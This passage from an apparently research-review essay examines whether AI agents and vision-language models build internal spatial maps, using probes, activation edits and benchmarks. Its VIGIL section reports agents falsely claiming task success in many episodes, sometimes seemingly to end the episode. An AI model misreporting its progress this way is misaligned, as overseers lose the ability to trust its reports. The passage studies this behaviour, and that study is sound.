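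Arghal and colleagues compared the agent's moves with the best moves on each decoded map. On average, 82.5% of its moves were optimal on the decoded map. Of the moves that were wrong on the real grid, an average of 57.9% were right on the decoded one. The researchers take this as a sign that many of the agent's mistakes come from an inaccurate map rather than a failure to pursue the goal.

The paper's other figures make incidental agreement a more likely explanation for much of this. The real grid accounts for 86.9% of the moves, slightly more than the decoded map does. Of the moves that were wrong on the decoded map, 61–87% were right on the real grid, depending on its size, so the agent evidently had better information than the probe recovered. The 57.9% figure also has no chance level to compare it with. On open floor, two of the four directions often lead towards the goal, so even a random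 move would often fit a wrong map.

The interventions don't show that the agent uses the map either. The researchers took pairs of 7 × 7 grids that differed in the position of the agent or the goal, so that no move was right in both, and copied activations from one run into the other. Copying a single layer never changed the move in 456 attempts. Copying every layer at once changed it, but only at the text of the grid or immediately before the action. The first is much like giving the model a different grid, and the second may replace a choice it has already made. The single-layer edits may have failed because the model holds the same information in several places, as Jiang's experiments would suggest. Even so, the decoded map doesn't yet qualify as a spatial model in the sense used here.

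After the model reasoned, the accuracy of the map decoded from its activations fell from 75% to 60%, while a probe's accuracy on its next move rose from 41.5% to 66.5% (chance is 25%). Longer plans were easier to decode before reasoning than after, although the probe got only 7.3% of five-move sequences entirely right (guessing would get 0.1%). Arghal and colleagues think reasoning shifts the model's activations from representing the layout towards representing the next move. That is plausible, but the model hasn't necessarily lost the layout, because the grid is still in its input.

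### Positions in sentences

Unlike a grid, which gives every position explicitly, an ordinary description requires a model to work out the layout from words such as "above". In *Linear Spatial World Models Emerge in Large Language Models*, Tehenan, Moya and colleagues (2025) gave a small Llama-3.2 model sentences such as "The cup is above the table", built from 61 objects and six spatial relations. Linear probes recovered the relation almost perfectly from the activations at the end of the sentence, but a probe could do this just by detecting words such as "above".

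The arrangement of the codes is more informative. In a map-like code, "left" and "right" should point in opposite directions, and "above and left" should be close to the sum of "above" and "left". Tehenan and colleagues found both patterns after compressing the activations to three dimensions. In layer 24, each pair like "left" and "right" was within about 12° of exactly opposite, and the flat diagonals were on average 6° from the matching sums.

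The full activations fit this pattern much less closely. "Left" and "right" were within about 15° of opposite, but "above" and "below" were 63° off, and "in front" and "behind" were 84° off, where 90° would mean no relation. The diagonals were 67° from the sums of their component directions. The three axes are therefore only part of what the model encodes about these words.

Tehenan and colleagues tested whether the model uses the axes by adding the code for a direction to its activations just before it answered a question about where an object was. The answer matched the added direction in all 100 attempts for "above", "below" and "left", 79 for "right", 62 for "in front" and 5 for "behind". They suspect that "in front of" is harder because it spans several words, but this doesn't explain why "behind", a single word, did far worse.

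This edit is more like the one that closed MolmoBot's gripper than the one that made its wrist compensate. Adding the code for "above" just before the model names a direction may make it produce the word "above" without changing any internal representation of where the cup is. A researcher could test this by making the same edit and asking where the table is relative to the cup. The model should answer "below" if the code represents the cup's position, but still answer "above" if the code only makes that word more likely.

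### Positions in pictures

Kang, Chen and colleagues came closer to such a test in *Linear Mechanisms for Spatiotemporal Reasoning in Vision Language Models* (2026). In a typical VLM, an encoder turns patches of the image into activations, which the language model receives before the question. The researchers ran models on a photograph and its mirror image, asked whether one object was to the left or right of another, and copied activations between the two runs.

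In early layers, copying the activations for the image patches changed the answer. In later layers, only copying the activations for the text changed it. Copying the activations for the objects' names alone changed the answer only in a narrow band of middle layers. So information about a dog's position, for example, seems to pass from the image patches to the word "dog", and then to the rest of the question.

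To isolate this code, Kang and colleagues placed objects at each of 16 positions in a 4 × 4 layout, on random backgrounds. For each object o they recorded the activations φ for its name and computed

Δ(i, j) = average over objects of [φ(o, i, j) − φ̄(o)],

where φ̄(o) is that object's average over all 16 positions. The subtraction removes what the model encodes about the object itself and leaves a code for where it is, which they call a spatial ID. The 16 codes formed roughly a 4 × 4 grid in activation space.

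Kang and colleagues then edited the models' activations on real photographs, adding the spatial ID for one position to an object's name and subtracting the ID for the mirrored position. Across 11 VLMs, edits chosen to reverse the answer did so 64–65% of the time in the median model, compared with 29.5% for random edits of the same size. They report scaling each ID to five times the length of the activations being edited. Unsurprisingly, random edits that large also disrupted many answers, so the gap between the two figures matters more than the 64%.

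The same codes changed answers about whether two objects were near or far apart and whether one object was between two others. An edit that only made the model more likely to say "right" would not do this, so the spatial IDs behave like positions, at least when the model answers questions.

But the spatial IDs represent positions in a picture. In LLaVA 1.5, moving an object's spatial ID up or down also changed whether the model placed the object in front of or behind something else. (The paper is inconsistent about whether "above" goes with "in front" or "behind".) Height is a reasonable clue to distance in photographs, because things further away on the floor appear higher up, but it fails for a lamp that hangs over the near end of a table. Kang and colleagues also found that a linear function of the labels marking each patch's place in the image accounts for about 85% of the variation in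 the spatial IDs.

An object's position in the picture changes when the camera turns, and it doesn't tell a robot how far to reach. MolmoBot's VLM represents the objects it isn't fetching largely by their position in the picture, but it encodes the distance to its target. Comparing the VLM before and after its training on robot demonstrations would show whether that training added the distance encoding.

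### The same maze in two formats

A model that builds the same internal map from any description of a layout should be able to find its way regardless of the description's format. Li, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Build Spatial World Models?*, tested four commercial models on mazes of 5 × 5 to 9 × 9 squares, presented either as a list of which squares connect or as a drawing made of characters for walls and open squares. The models had to give the whole route at once. The table shows the percentage of 5 × 5 mazes each model solved, with a plain prompt and with an instruction to think step by step first.

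| Model | List, plain | Drawing, plain | List, step by step | Drawing, step by step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-2.5-Flash | 8 | 34 | 86 | 34 |
| GPT-5-mini | 32 | 32 | 30 | 32 |
| Claude-Haiku-4.5 | 0 | 0 | 78 | 26 |
| DeepSeek-Chat | 14 | 16 | 74 | 30 |

Three of the four models did far better with the list when they reasoned step by step. With the plain prompt, this advantage disappeared, and Gemini did better with the drawing. GPT-5-mini did about equally badly with both.

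These models evidently don't convert both formats into the same usable map. They may still have a map, and Li and colleagues acknowledge that their evidence is behavioural. A model might misread the drawing and then plan sensibly on the wrong map, so a low score on the drawing is weak evidence against a spatial map. A model might also solve the list without anything spatial, by following connections from square to square. Gemini wrote out this kind of search in a related task about distances. The search requires no notion of left or up, so a high score on the list is also weak evidence that a model has a spatial map.

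The formats may also differ in difficulty even for a solver that reads both perfectly. In the list, walls lie between squares, but in the drawing they take up squares of their own, so drawing the same maze requires extra rows and columns.

GPT-OSS-20B did much better with character grids, choosing an optimal move 97.3% of the time on 7 × 7 grids. But it received an updated grid after every move, whereas a model that writes out a whole route has to keep track of its position after each move, and its errors accumulate. Even with 97.3% accuracy per move, a model would complete ten moves without a mistake only 76% of the time, if the errors were independent.

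Researchers could test for a common map more directly with a probe. They could train it to read a maze's layout from a model's activations when mazes are given as lists, then try it on drawings of new mazes. If the probe still worked, the model would be encoding layouts the same way in both formats, even if it planned badly with one of them.

### Objects that have left the view

In *Probing Spatial State Representations in Visual Foundation Models*, Yin, Cai and colleagues (2026) tested ten visual models on video, where objects can leave the view and retaining their positions can be useful. The videos came from a camera moving through static indoor scenes. The researchers trained probes on the unchanged models' activations for tasks at four levels: identifying the structure of the visible scene, locating the direction of objects no longer in view, predicting how a movement would change the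 view, and choosing a movement towards a goal.

The table gives results for six of the models. Fast3R reconstructs scenes in three dimensions, VideoMAE and V-JEPA2 encode video, Wan generates video, DINOv2 encodes images, and Qwen2.5-VL is a VLM. The camera score runs from 0 to 1 and measures how well a probe recovered the camera's position and angle. The last two columns show how often a probe picked the correct future view from 828 candidates, in one jump and by adding up successive movements, respectively. Chance is about 0.1%.

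| Model | Camera score | Error for unseen objects | One jump | Successive movements |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast3R | 0.39 | 32.8° | 1.3% | 1.9% |
| VideoMAE | 0.20 | 36.5° | 5.3% | 6.9% |
| V-JEPA2 | 0.19 | 45.3° | 6.3% | 15.9% |
| Wan | 0.07 | 62.4° | 2.6% | 4.1% |
| DINOv2 | 0.04 | 65.4° | 23.7% | 9.0% |
| Qwen2.5-VL | 0.03 | 68.6° | 17.1% | 9.0% |

No model was best at everything, even within the visible scene. Fast3R led on the camera's position and angle, while DINOv2 was better at telling individual objects apart. Fast3R may have led partly because its training data included some of the test scenes.

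The models that did best on the camera's position also did best on objects out of view. This makes sense, since working out where a sofa is after turning away from it requires knowing how far one has turned. But a good score doesn't prove that a model remembered the sofa. When Yin and colleagues gave the probe only the current frame, its error grew by about 10° for V-JEPA2 and Wan, but didn't clearly change for VideoMAE, which had one of the best scores. A probe might guess the object's direction from the visible part of the room. It also received a code for the object taken from the earlier frames, which may have contained hints about the object's position.

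For all eight models that the researchers compared, the error for unseen objects was larger after 24 frames of video than after 8. VideoMAE's error rose from 29.6° to 54.8°. The longer videos also ended at a different viewpoint, so the extra frames may not be the cause.

At the third level, the probes used information about movement but did not always predict well. Giving the V-JEPA2 probe the wrong movement made it much worse at choosing between similar views. Yet in a separate test, it found the correct next view only 13.0% of the time, while assuming the view would stay the same succeeded 19.9% of the time.

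At the fourth level, probes on four models chose which of two camera movements would lead towards a goal image, and were right 76–80% of the time. A probe that received only the two movements was right 67.8% of the time, so the models' activations improved accuracy. When the probes had to produce a movement instead, the goal image didn't reliably help. Replacing it with the wrong image changed the movement's direction by 30–46°, but didn't reliably make the movement less useful.

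Of the ten models, Qwen2.5-VL is the most similar to those that control language-using agents, and it was among the worst at locating unseen objects. However, Yin and colleagues used activations computed without combining frames over time, so the probe had to combine them. The result therefore doesn't show what the complete model could work out from a video.

Yin and colleagues also point out that they encoded each video separately, from its first frame. Their results show what a probe can extract from a recording, but not whether any of the models keeps an estimate and updates it as the camera moves.

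### Tracking without a map in view

An agent tracks a position if it keeps that position up to date when its current input doesn't supply it. Most of the findings above concern the easier task of working out positions from the current input. GPT-OSS-20B had the whole grid in its input, Llama-3.2 had a sentence about a scene in which nothing moved, and Kang and colleagues' spatial IDs describe objects in a picture the model has just received. The tests with unseen objects come closest to tracking, and in those tests only V-JEPA2 and Wan clearly benefited from the earlier frames.

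Arghal and colleagues also tried a version that hid the parts of the grid the agent had not yet seen. GPT-OSS-20B returned to places it had already explored, ran into walls and headed for dead ends it had already found. GPT-5.1-Thinking, a much stronger model, made the same mistakes except for running into walls. In their written reasoning, the models concentrated on the next step and rarely considered their past moves. The researchers set this version aside, so they have no decoded maps from it. The text still showed the agent's position and every square it had seen, so this version did not really test position tracking either. The failures suggest that the models used that information poorly when planning.

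Better evidence of tracking comes from small networks trained specifically on movement. The Manhattan taxi network computed its current intersection from a starting point and a series of turns. In *Cognitive Maps in Language Models*, Baumgartner, Burgess and Spens (2025) trained models with the small, old GPT-2 design on paths through grids. The model trained on random walks developed a map-like code for space, while those trained on shortest paths relied on the sequence of directions. Further training on random walks improved the shortest-path models' performance but didn't change this strategy. The taxi networks differed in much the same way, so training on exploration seems to encourage a map more than training on efficient routes does.

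General language models learn from all kinds of text, including descriptions of real places, so we can't tell from either result which strategy they use. A researcher could test this by giving a model a starting point and a series of turns and distances, with no map and no running record of its position. After each move, she could decode the model's position from its internal state, edit that state so that the decoded position shifts two squares east, and ask for the next move towards a goal. A model that tracks its position should head for the goal as if it were two squares further east.

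## How accurate are agents' own reports of their surroundings and progress?

A simulator records where everything is, so researchers can check an agent's reports without examining its network. These checks measure how reliable the reports are, but they don't show what guides the agent's movements.

### Maps written on request

Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Theory of Space*, had models explore simulated rooms and write out a map as they went. The standard layout had three connected rooms of 6 × 6 squares, with four objects in each room. Each model started with a list of the objects and the number of rooms. It could turn by a multiple of 90°, look at whatever lay within a 90° field of view, or jump to an object it could see. It had up to 20 steps to learn the layout and decided when to stop. Afterwards it answered questions about directions, positions and viewpoints.

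In the text version, the agent received a coarse description each time it looked, such as a chair that is "front-left and near". In the visual version, it saw a rendered image of the same layout. Comparing the two helps separate trouble with seeing from trouble combining observations.

At each step, the researchers asked the agent for the coordinates and facing direction of every object it had seen, with its starting point as the origin. They also asked for a second map of only the objects in view. The final map's score is the average of three scores, for the objects' positions, their facing directions and the directions between pairs of objects. The position score is

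(K/N) · e^(−RMSE/L),

where N is the number of objects, K is the number the agent placed, RMSE is the error in their positions and L is their typical distance from the origin. If L is 6 squares, an agent that places 9 of 12 objects perfectly scores 0.75, and so does one that places all 12 with an error of about 1.7 squares. A low score can therefore mean that the agent misplaced objects or that it never found them.

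The six models were GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro, Claude Sonnet 4.5, GLM-4.6V, Qwen3-VL-235B and InternVL3.5-241B. Zhang and colleagues analysed the maps of the first two in detail. The table gives their scores in per cent.

| | GPT-5.2, text | Gemini 3 Pro, text | GPT-5.2, images | Gemini 3 Pro, images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Final map, overall | 80.0 | 81.4 | 32.2 | 52.1 |
| Final map, positions | 75.1 | 75.5 | 42.0 | 62.5 |
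| Final map, facing | 91.0 | 92.5 | 20.2 | 32.2 |
| Newly seen objects, position | 86.8 | 88.2 | 72.4 | 68.5 |
| Newly seen objects, facing | 100 | 99.9 | 33.5 | 43.8 |
| Agent's own position | 86.7 | 85.2 | 64.7 | 73.9 |
| Agent's own heading | 98.0 | 99.9 | 93.3 | 98.8 |

The models are worst at recognising which way an object faces. When given images, neither model did much better on its final map than guessing among four directions, which would succeed about 25% of the time. The text version often states the facing direction outright, so most of the gap between the versions on this measure comes from errors in vision.

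The agents reported their heading well, a task that requires only adding up quarter turns. They reported their position less accurately, especially with images. An agent moves by jumping to objects, so if it has misplaced an object on its map, it will probably misplace itself when it jumps there.

Zhang and colleagues also blame the poor final maps on unstable beliefs, because agents often placed an object correctly at first and wrongly later. This explanation fits GPT-5.2 better than Gemini. With images, GPT-5.2's position score fell from 72.4% for newly seen objects to 42.0% on the final map, while Gemini's fell only from 68.5% to 62.5%. Part of GPT-5.2's drop may also come from objects it never found, since it tended to rush to each new door and leave rooms half explored.

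The direct measure of stability is how often a new map places an already seen object at least as accurately as the previous map did. For positions, this happened 56–62% of the time with images and 68% with text. But random variation in writing the map would also lower this score. If a model worked out each position afresh, with the same typical error each time, up to half of its new positions would be worse than the previous ones even if it had forgotten nothing. Asking for the map several times at the same step would show how much of the instability comes from this random variation.

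Poor exploration also accounts for some of the wrong answers. When the models received a log of observations from a simple scripted explorer instead of exploring on their own, GPT-5.2's accuracy on the spatial questions with images rose from 46.0% to 57.1%, and Gemini's rose from 57.3% to 60.5%. The script needed about 9 steps, while the models took about 14 or more. Three people who explored a few scenes of the same kind averaged 96.4%.

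### After the furniture moves

In a further test, the researchers secretly moved or turned four objects after the agent had explored, then had it explore again to find the changes. With text, GPT-5.2 and Gemini both found nearly all the changes. With images, GPT-5.2 scored 68.0% at identifying moved objects and 14.3% for turned ones, while Gemini scored 82.5% and 23.9%.

Zhang and colleagues call the underlying problem belief inertia, meaning that an agent keeps its old map despite new evidence. In their tests with images, GPT-5.2 reported a turned object's old facing direction 68.9% of the time, and Gemini did so 51.1% of the time.

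These figures don't establish that an old belief overrode what the agent saw. A model that can barely tell which way a chair faces may give the same wrong answer to both images without relying on memory. Showing the changed room to an agent that had never seen the original would help test this. If that agent reported the old direction equally often, the cause would be poor vision. The result for moved objects is better evidence of inertia, because the researchers measured whether the remaining errors pointed back towards where the agent had previously placed the object. This measure was 34.7% for GPT-5.2 with images and 14.4% for Gemini, compared with 12.5% and 5.7% with text.

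### What a written map can show

Zhang and colleagues ask the model to write a map, a procedure they call belief probing. The map is a verbal report, because the researchers don't read the network's activations, although a summary from the Stanford AI Lab presents the procedure as a way of opening the black box. The model may compose the map only when asked, by going back over the observations in its input.

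Checks by Zhang and colleagues suggest that the models don't normally answer from the maps they write. When the models were given the true map, their accuracy on the spatial questions rose to about 95%, so the format holds enough information. But when a model had to write its own map before answering, it did slightly worse than when it answered directly. The researchers conclude that the model's internal belief is richer than the map it writes. The model may instead have no such belief and answer each question from the log of observations, which is more reliable than a map full of errors.

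A written map is still useful evidence. A largely correct one, like those in the text version, shows that the model can work out the layout from what it has seen, whether or not it had done so before writing the map. A sequence of maps also shows when an error first appeared. A bad map is weaker evidence, because the model may have made the error while writing the map.

The quality of an agent's map also correlated with its accuracy on the questions. For the two models, the correlations were 0.57 and 0.65 with images and 0.42 and 0.47 with text, so map quality accounts for roughly a third to two fifths of the variation in accuracy with images and about a fifth with text. Some correlation would be expected even if the agent never consulted a map, since an agent that missed a room will both draw it badly and answer questions about it badly. Because the questions call for written answers, the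 correlation is between two kinds of report and doesn't test whether the map agrees with whatever guides the agent's movements.

### Finishing a task and saying so

An agent's reports about its progress are easier to check against what it has done. Chen, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Done, But Not Sure*, introduced VIGIL, a test that scores what an agent does separately from what it reports. Its 1,000 episodes take place in simulated houses and range from clicking on a visible object to finding, fetching and placing one. The agent sees only its own camera image and gets no map, no coordinates and no feedback on whether an action worked. Its memory is a record of up to 20 past turns, including any notes it wrote.

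The agent should end every episode by reporting a status such as "success", "fail", "on" or "closed". A program compares this report with the simulator's true state. The first score, W, is the share of episodes in which the world ends up in the required state. The second, B, is the share in which the agent also reports that state correctly. An agent that runs out of steps before reporting gets no credit under B, even if it has done the task.

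Doubao-Seed-1.8 and InternVL3.5-38B show why it matters to measure completion and reporting separately. Out of 1,000 episodes, Doubao completed 404 (W = 40.4%) and InternVL completed 399 (W = 39.9%), so a test based only on the state of the world would have given them nearly the same score. But Doubao correctly reported 371 of its completed episodes, or 92% (B = 37.1%), while InternVL correctly reported 174, or 44% (B = 17.4%).

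The table shows the ten models, out of 20, that Chen and colleagues examined most closely. The third column is B divided by W, the share of completed tasks that the model correctly reported. The last two columns show the change in percentage points when the agents received some feedback on their actions.

| Model | W (%) | B (%) | Completed tasks reported (%) | Change in W | Change in B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
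| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 57.7 | 56.4 | 98 | +13.9 | +13.0 |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 46.7 | 37.8 | 81 | +8.0 | +12.1 |
| Doubao-Seed-1.8 | 40.4 | 37.1 | 92 | +12.1 | +12.6 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 42.0 | 36.2 | 86 | +11.3 | +12.1 |
| Qwen3-VL-32B, thinking | 30.7 | 26.4 | 86 | +4.0 | +1.4 |
| GPT-5.4 | 29.2 | 24.7 | 85 | +4.5 | +2.3 |
| MiMo-Embodied-7B | 29.5 | 21.3 | 72 | +3.0 | 0.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 25.2 | 21.1 | 84 | +2.7 | +0.9 |
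| Qwen3-VL-32B | 39.2 | 18.9 | 48 | +2.6 | +3.0 |
| InternVL3.5-38B | 39.9 | 17.4 | 44 | −0.6 | +1.5 |

This panel includes newer models than *Theory of Space* does, but it too predates the strongest models of autumn 2026, so the scores are a poor guide to what the best current systems can do. Of the two versions of Qwen3-VL-32B, the one that reasons before acting completed fewer tasks but reported a far larger share of those it completed.

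### False reports and missing reports

The share of completed tasks that an agent correctly reports doesn't show what it claims when it fails. Claude Sonnet 4 correctly reported 84% of its completed tasks but made a false report in 69.9% of all episodes. Its false reports outnumbered its correct reports of completed tasks by more than three to one. GPT-5.4 made false reports in 54.0% of episodes and Gemini 3.1 Pro in 24.6%. B alone doesn't capture these false reports, because an agent that fails scores zero whether it admits the failure or claims success.

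InternVL had the opposite problem, ending 66.1% of its episodes without any report. It made no report in 201 of the 225 tasks that it completed without earning credit. After reaching the required state, it mostly kept moving about until its steps ran out. When any of the ten models reported correctly, it usually did so within a step or two of completing the task, so the missing reports weren't just late.

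Depending on the model, between 65% and 88% of the false claims of success came when the agent had made no measurable progress, not even moving closer to its target. Chen and colleagues point out that the agent may have misjudged the situation, or it may have used the report to end the episode regardless of the situation.

The results are a little clearer when the agent only has to look at something and report its state, such as whether a lamp is on. GPT-5.4 met the task's requirement for the state of the world in 92.8% of these episodes, and both met it and gave a correct report in 72.0%. For Gemini 3.1 Pro, the figures were 95.2% and 90.4%. Some models' reports are therefore often wrong or missing even when the agent doesn't have to carry or open anything.

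To test whether agents' trouble with moving causes their trouble with reporting, the experimenters told them after each action whether the target had been too far away and whether something had blocked their path. The feedback did not reveal whether the task was complete. As the table shows, four models gained 12 or 13 points on B, and the other six gained 3 points or less. Qwen3.6-27B gained more on B than on W, so it must also have reported a larger share of the tasks it completed. Claude Sonnet 4 made far fewer false reports (down 23.0 points), but it more often failed to report (up 8.5 points) and made hardly any more correct reports. Trouble with moving therefore explains only part of the trouble with reporting.

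VIGIL measures how far an agent's reports differ from the actual state of the world, not from the agent's own spatial model. When InternVL finishes a task but says nothing and keeps exploring, both its silence and its movements are what one would expect from an agent that hasn't registered its success. Reporting also ends the episode, so the agent can't say one thing while its movements show another.

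Most of the reports concern the state of a task, not a position. The closest to spatial reports are those from episodes where the agent must approach an object it can see and then report success, which amounts to saying that it is near enough. InternVL got near enough in 57.6% of these episodes and correctly reported success in 18.4%, while Gemini 3.1 Pro got near enough in 52.8% and correctly reported success in 52.0%.

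### Saying where one is

Zheng, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested knowledge of position more directly in *Lost on Campus*. They reconstructed parts of a university campus from video and had eight VLMs walk to a place shown in a photograph, usually 5 to 25 m away. In a separate test, the models had to match a ground-level view to one of four positions on an overhead map. They had to identify either the agent's own position or, with that position marked, the goal's. The models averaged 39.6%, compared with 25% for guessing. Gemini 3 Flash, the best navigator, scored 41.7%. The models did much better (64.9%) at naming the movements that led from one view to the next, which requires only egocentric information.

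On the walks, agents often came close to the goal but didn't stop there. Gemini 3 Flash came within 5 m of it on 67.7% of trips and stopped within 5 m on 49.6%. For InternVL3.5-8B, the figures were 48.6% and 13.7%. InternVL walked 44 m on average with almost no net progress, so it probably came across many of its goals by wandering. Coming close to the goal therefore doesn't show that an agent had worked out where it was.

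If agents steer badly because they don't know where they are, telling them should help. Zheng and colleagues tested this with Qwen3.5-27B on 150 trips. Providing an overhead map raised the share of trips that ended within 5 m of the goal by 4 percentage points, or six trips. Marking the agent's position and heading on the map brought no further improvement, and marking only the goal made the result slightly worse than having no map. With both marked, the share rose by 10 points. Showing an agent its own position on a map evidently helps little unless the map also shows the goal.

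*360CityArena* (Watanabe, Miyai and colleagues, 2026) found no reliable benefit in a harder setting, a virtual copy of Tokyo's Akihabara district made from street-level video. It tested GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Qwen2.5-VL-32B and two sizes of InternVL3.5. In one task, an agent had to look around and name its starting cell on a 5 × 5 grid. Gemini did best, with 12% right, while people who knew the area got 68%. There were only 25 trials, so Gemini's score means three correct answers, and guessing would produce about one.

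In the other tasks, the agents normally saw a map with a marker for their position and heading. When the experimenters removed the marker for GPT-5, its success at finding a landmark from a description rose from 16% to 24%, and its success at questions about how landmarks relate to each other rose from 32% to 48%. Its other scores barely changed. With 25 trials per task, the two rises amount to only two and four trials, too few to show that the marker did harm, but it clearly didn't help much. Even when the task was to follow a map to a marked destination, GPT-5 succeeded on no trials with the marker and one without it. Watanabe and colleagues suspect that the agents have trouble lining the map up with what they see. The map-following routes were also far longer than the walks on the campus, averaging 124 to 347 m depending on difficulty, which left more chances to go wrong.

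An agent that names the wrong grid cell may still have a good estimate of the distance to the next corner. Naming the cell and steering may need different spatial information, as in Schenk's account of D.F.

### Answers that contradict each other

Researchers can also test an agent's answers against one another, without knowing the correct answers. If an agent puts the sofa east of the table, it should put the table west of the sofa. *MetaSpace* (Xu, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) turns rules like this into an automatic test. Some rules are logical and others are geometrical. For example, the direct route between two places can't be longer than a route through a third, and an object that looks twice as large should be half as far away.

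One study used consistency rules to check six agents' answers about recorded trips by a household robot, a robot arm and a drone. On average, their answers avoided contradictions in 44% to 52% of tests, compared with 96% for people. The agents did worst on directions, at below 38%, and better on sizes and distances.

One of the rules requires that a move northeast followed by a move north count as northeast overall. That is too strict if "northeast" means roughly northeast, because someone who goes 1 m northeast and then 10 m north ends up almost exactly north of where they started. But people scored 0.96, so this can't explain much of the gap.

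An agent's answers can be consistent but wrong. For example, an agent that correctly read every answer from a mirror-image map of the room would never contradict itself. The agents that Xu and colleagues tested did contradict themselves, so they can't have been reading every answer correctly from the same map, accurate or not. They may have had no single map, or they may have had one and made mistakes in turning it into words, and their answers alone can't show which.

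## Do agents hold spatial information that their answers get wrong?

Researchers can test whether an agent that answers badly has a good internal estimate by asking it for a quantity and using a probe to read that quantity from its activations just before it answers. If the probe is more accurate than the answer, the difference in accuracy is a probe-report gap.

### A car's own speed

Winter, Englmeier and Flohr (2026), in *Speed in the Blind Spot*, looked for such gaps in VLMs that answered questions about driving but didn't drive. Each model received five images from a car's front camera, taken half a second apart on real roads. The researchers asked how fast the car was going, how fast another vehicle marked with a green box was going, or how fast the car should go in the next few seconds. They then trained linear probes on the models' activations at the end of the prompt, using 6,000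 labelled examples, and tested the probes on different scenes.

Even a perfect estimate of speed isn't a map, because speed describes motion rather than position. But an agent needs to know its speed to track its position by path integration. If its speed estimate is off by 10 km/h, the error in its estimated position grows by 2.8 m every second.

In the three models that Winter and colleagues examined most closely, probes recovered the car's own speed with an average error of 4.7 to 5.8 km/h, while the models' answers were off by 10.2 to 16.8 km/h. These answers were barely useful, because always answering 20.2 km/h, the median speed in the test, would have given an average error of 10.5 km/h.

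The probes did not consistently outperform the models' answers on the other vehicle's speed. The researchers asked for one of three classes (stopped, slow, or above 18 km/h) and used a score on which random guessing gets 33.3 and a perfect model gets 100. With five images, the probes scored between 29.1 and 49.7, which was higher than the answers in four of the six models and lower in the other two. Marking the vehicle in all five images instead of just the last one didn't improve the answers, so the models probably weren't just failing to track the right vehicle.

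Winter and colleagues conclude that these models encode another vehicle's speed only weakly. That seems right for the activations they probed, but the result depends on the question they asked the models. When they asked about the car's own speed instead, probes predicted the other vehicle's speed better, with a median score of 52.5 compared with 39.2. Vehicles in the same traffic often move at similar speeds, so these predictions may have been based partly on information about the car's own speed.

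### Is the comparison fair?

The probe learned from 6,000 labelled examples, while the model had to answer without any. The probe could therefore learn which speeds are common in these recordings, which helps a lot because guessing the same speed every time already gets within 10.5 km/h.

A rank correlation removes this advantage because it measures only whether faster scenes get higher estimates, so rescaling a model's answers wouldn't change it. For the car's own speed, the rank correlation with the truth was 0.81–0.87 for the probes and 0.30–0.58 for the answers. The answers therefore contain less information about speed than the probes' estimates, and a badly chosen scale can't explain the whole gap.

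The probe could also learn what fast and slow scenes look like. With a single image, which shows almost no motion, probes still scored 55.8 to 62.3 on the three classes, presumably by using clues such as the type of road and whether there was a queue ahead. With five images they scored 74.1 to 82.3. The improvement suggests that the activations carry evidence of motion, but the probes can achieve much of their score without it. Training a probe directly on the images, or on an untrained network, would show how much it can learn from the labelled examples alone.

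In the most revealing test of fairness, the researchers wrote the car's correct speed into the prompt. The model then only had to sort that speed into one of three classes, which the prompt also defined. The table shows the scores for the car's own speed.

| Model | Answer, five images | Probe, five images | Answer, one image and speed in prompt | Probe, one image and speed in prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
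| Cosmos-Reason1 | 33.1 | 82.3 | 57.2 | 96.6 |
| Cosmos-Reason2 | 36.2 | 75.3 | 65.2 | 95.4 |
| Qwen2.5-VL | 27.8 | 77.4 | 50.2 | 96.9 |
| Qwen3-VL | 40.9 | 77.3 | 78.8 | 96.9 |
| LLaVA-Video | 25.3 | 74.1 | 37.2 | 96.9 |
| InternVL2.5 | 23.4 | 75.9 | 56.5 | 97.1 |

Most of the models still answered badly, with gaps of 18 to 60 points. LLaVA-Video's gap was wider than it had been with five images and no written speed. Trouble seeing motion can't explain any of this, so much of the gap in the three-class test probably comes from trouble sorting speeds into the classes. The gap in km/h is better evidence that the models hold information they don't report, because giving a speed in km/h requires no sorting.

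Even so, a model may not give one consistent answer to compare with the probe. Across the models, 15.6% of the paired answers to five-image questions directly contradicted each other. For example, a model might call a vehicle stopped in the three-class test but give it a speed of at least 18 km/h in the other test. The prompt also influences the answers more than the images do. When the researchers added a speed from the wrong class to the prompt, the median score for the car's own speed fell to 11, far below the score expected from guessing.

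### Missing knowledge or missing expression?

The probes had been trained on labelled examples, so Winter and colleagues then fine-tuned Qwen3-VL to answer using 20,275 labelled examples. Its score for the car's own speed rose from 40.9 to 90.1. A new probe on the fine-tuned model scored 89.0, so the gap between the probe and the answers had disappeared.

Probe scores roughly indicate what the training added. Before fine-tuning, a linear probe on Qwen3-VL's activations already scored 77.3. If the model had only learned to express what this probe could read, its answers would have risen to about 77, roughly three quarters of the actual improvement. The rest must have come from extracting more information from the images or using information that a linear probe misses. For the other vehicle's speed, the answers rose from 30.5 to 71.0, but the original probe scored only 41.1. By the same reasoning,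 better expression accounts for about a quarter of that improvement, and most of the information the model needed was missing from its original activations or hard for the probe to read.

This estimate probably overstates the role of expression, because 20,275 examples are enough to teach a model a new skill. After training on the three classes, the model's answers in km/h got worse, and its average error for the car's own speed rose from 10.4 to 15.5 km/h. If the training had helped the model express a speed estimate it could already form, its answers to other questions about speed should have improved too. Training on km/h instead reduced the error to 2.9 km/h and produced a score of 88.7 on the three classes, even though the model had not trained on them.

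The relevant information was at least present in what the model extracted from the images. When the researchers froze the part of Qwen3-VL that processes images and trained only the language model, the score for the car's own speed still reached 89.0. Repeating the fine-tuning with 10, 100 and 1,000 examples could better separate what the model knows from what it can express, because a model that only needs to learn how to express an estimate should improve after very few examples.

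The study also includes one model built to drive, the VLA Alpamayo-1.5. Its probe scored 74.4 on the car's own speed, while its answers scored 44.3. On the other vehicle's speed, its probe scored 60.7, well above Qwen3-VL's 41.1, but its answers scored 29.7, which is worse than guessing. Training on driving may therefore have strengthened the model's encoding of other vehicles without improving its answers about them. The comparison with Qwen3-VL isn't controlled, since the models differ in design and Alpamayo-1.5 had trained on data derived from the same recordings. Fine-tuning narrowed Alpamayo-1.5's gaps but didn't close them, with answers reaching 79.4 for its own speed and 52.9 for the other vehicle's, compared with 83.0 and 63.6 for the probes.

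Alpamayo-1.5 has an action expert that plans the car's path, but Winter and colleagues left it out and tested only the language output. So their result doesn't show whether the action expert would use the speed that a probe can read.

### The end of a described route

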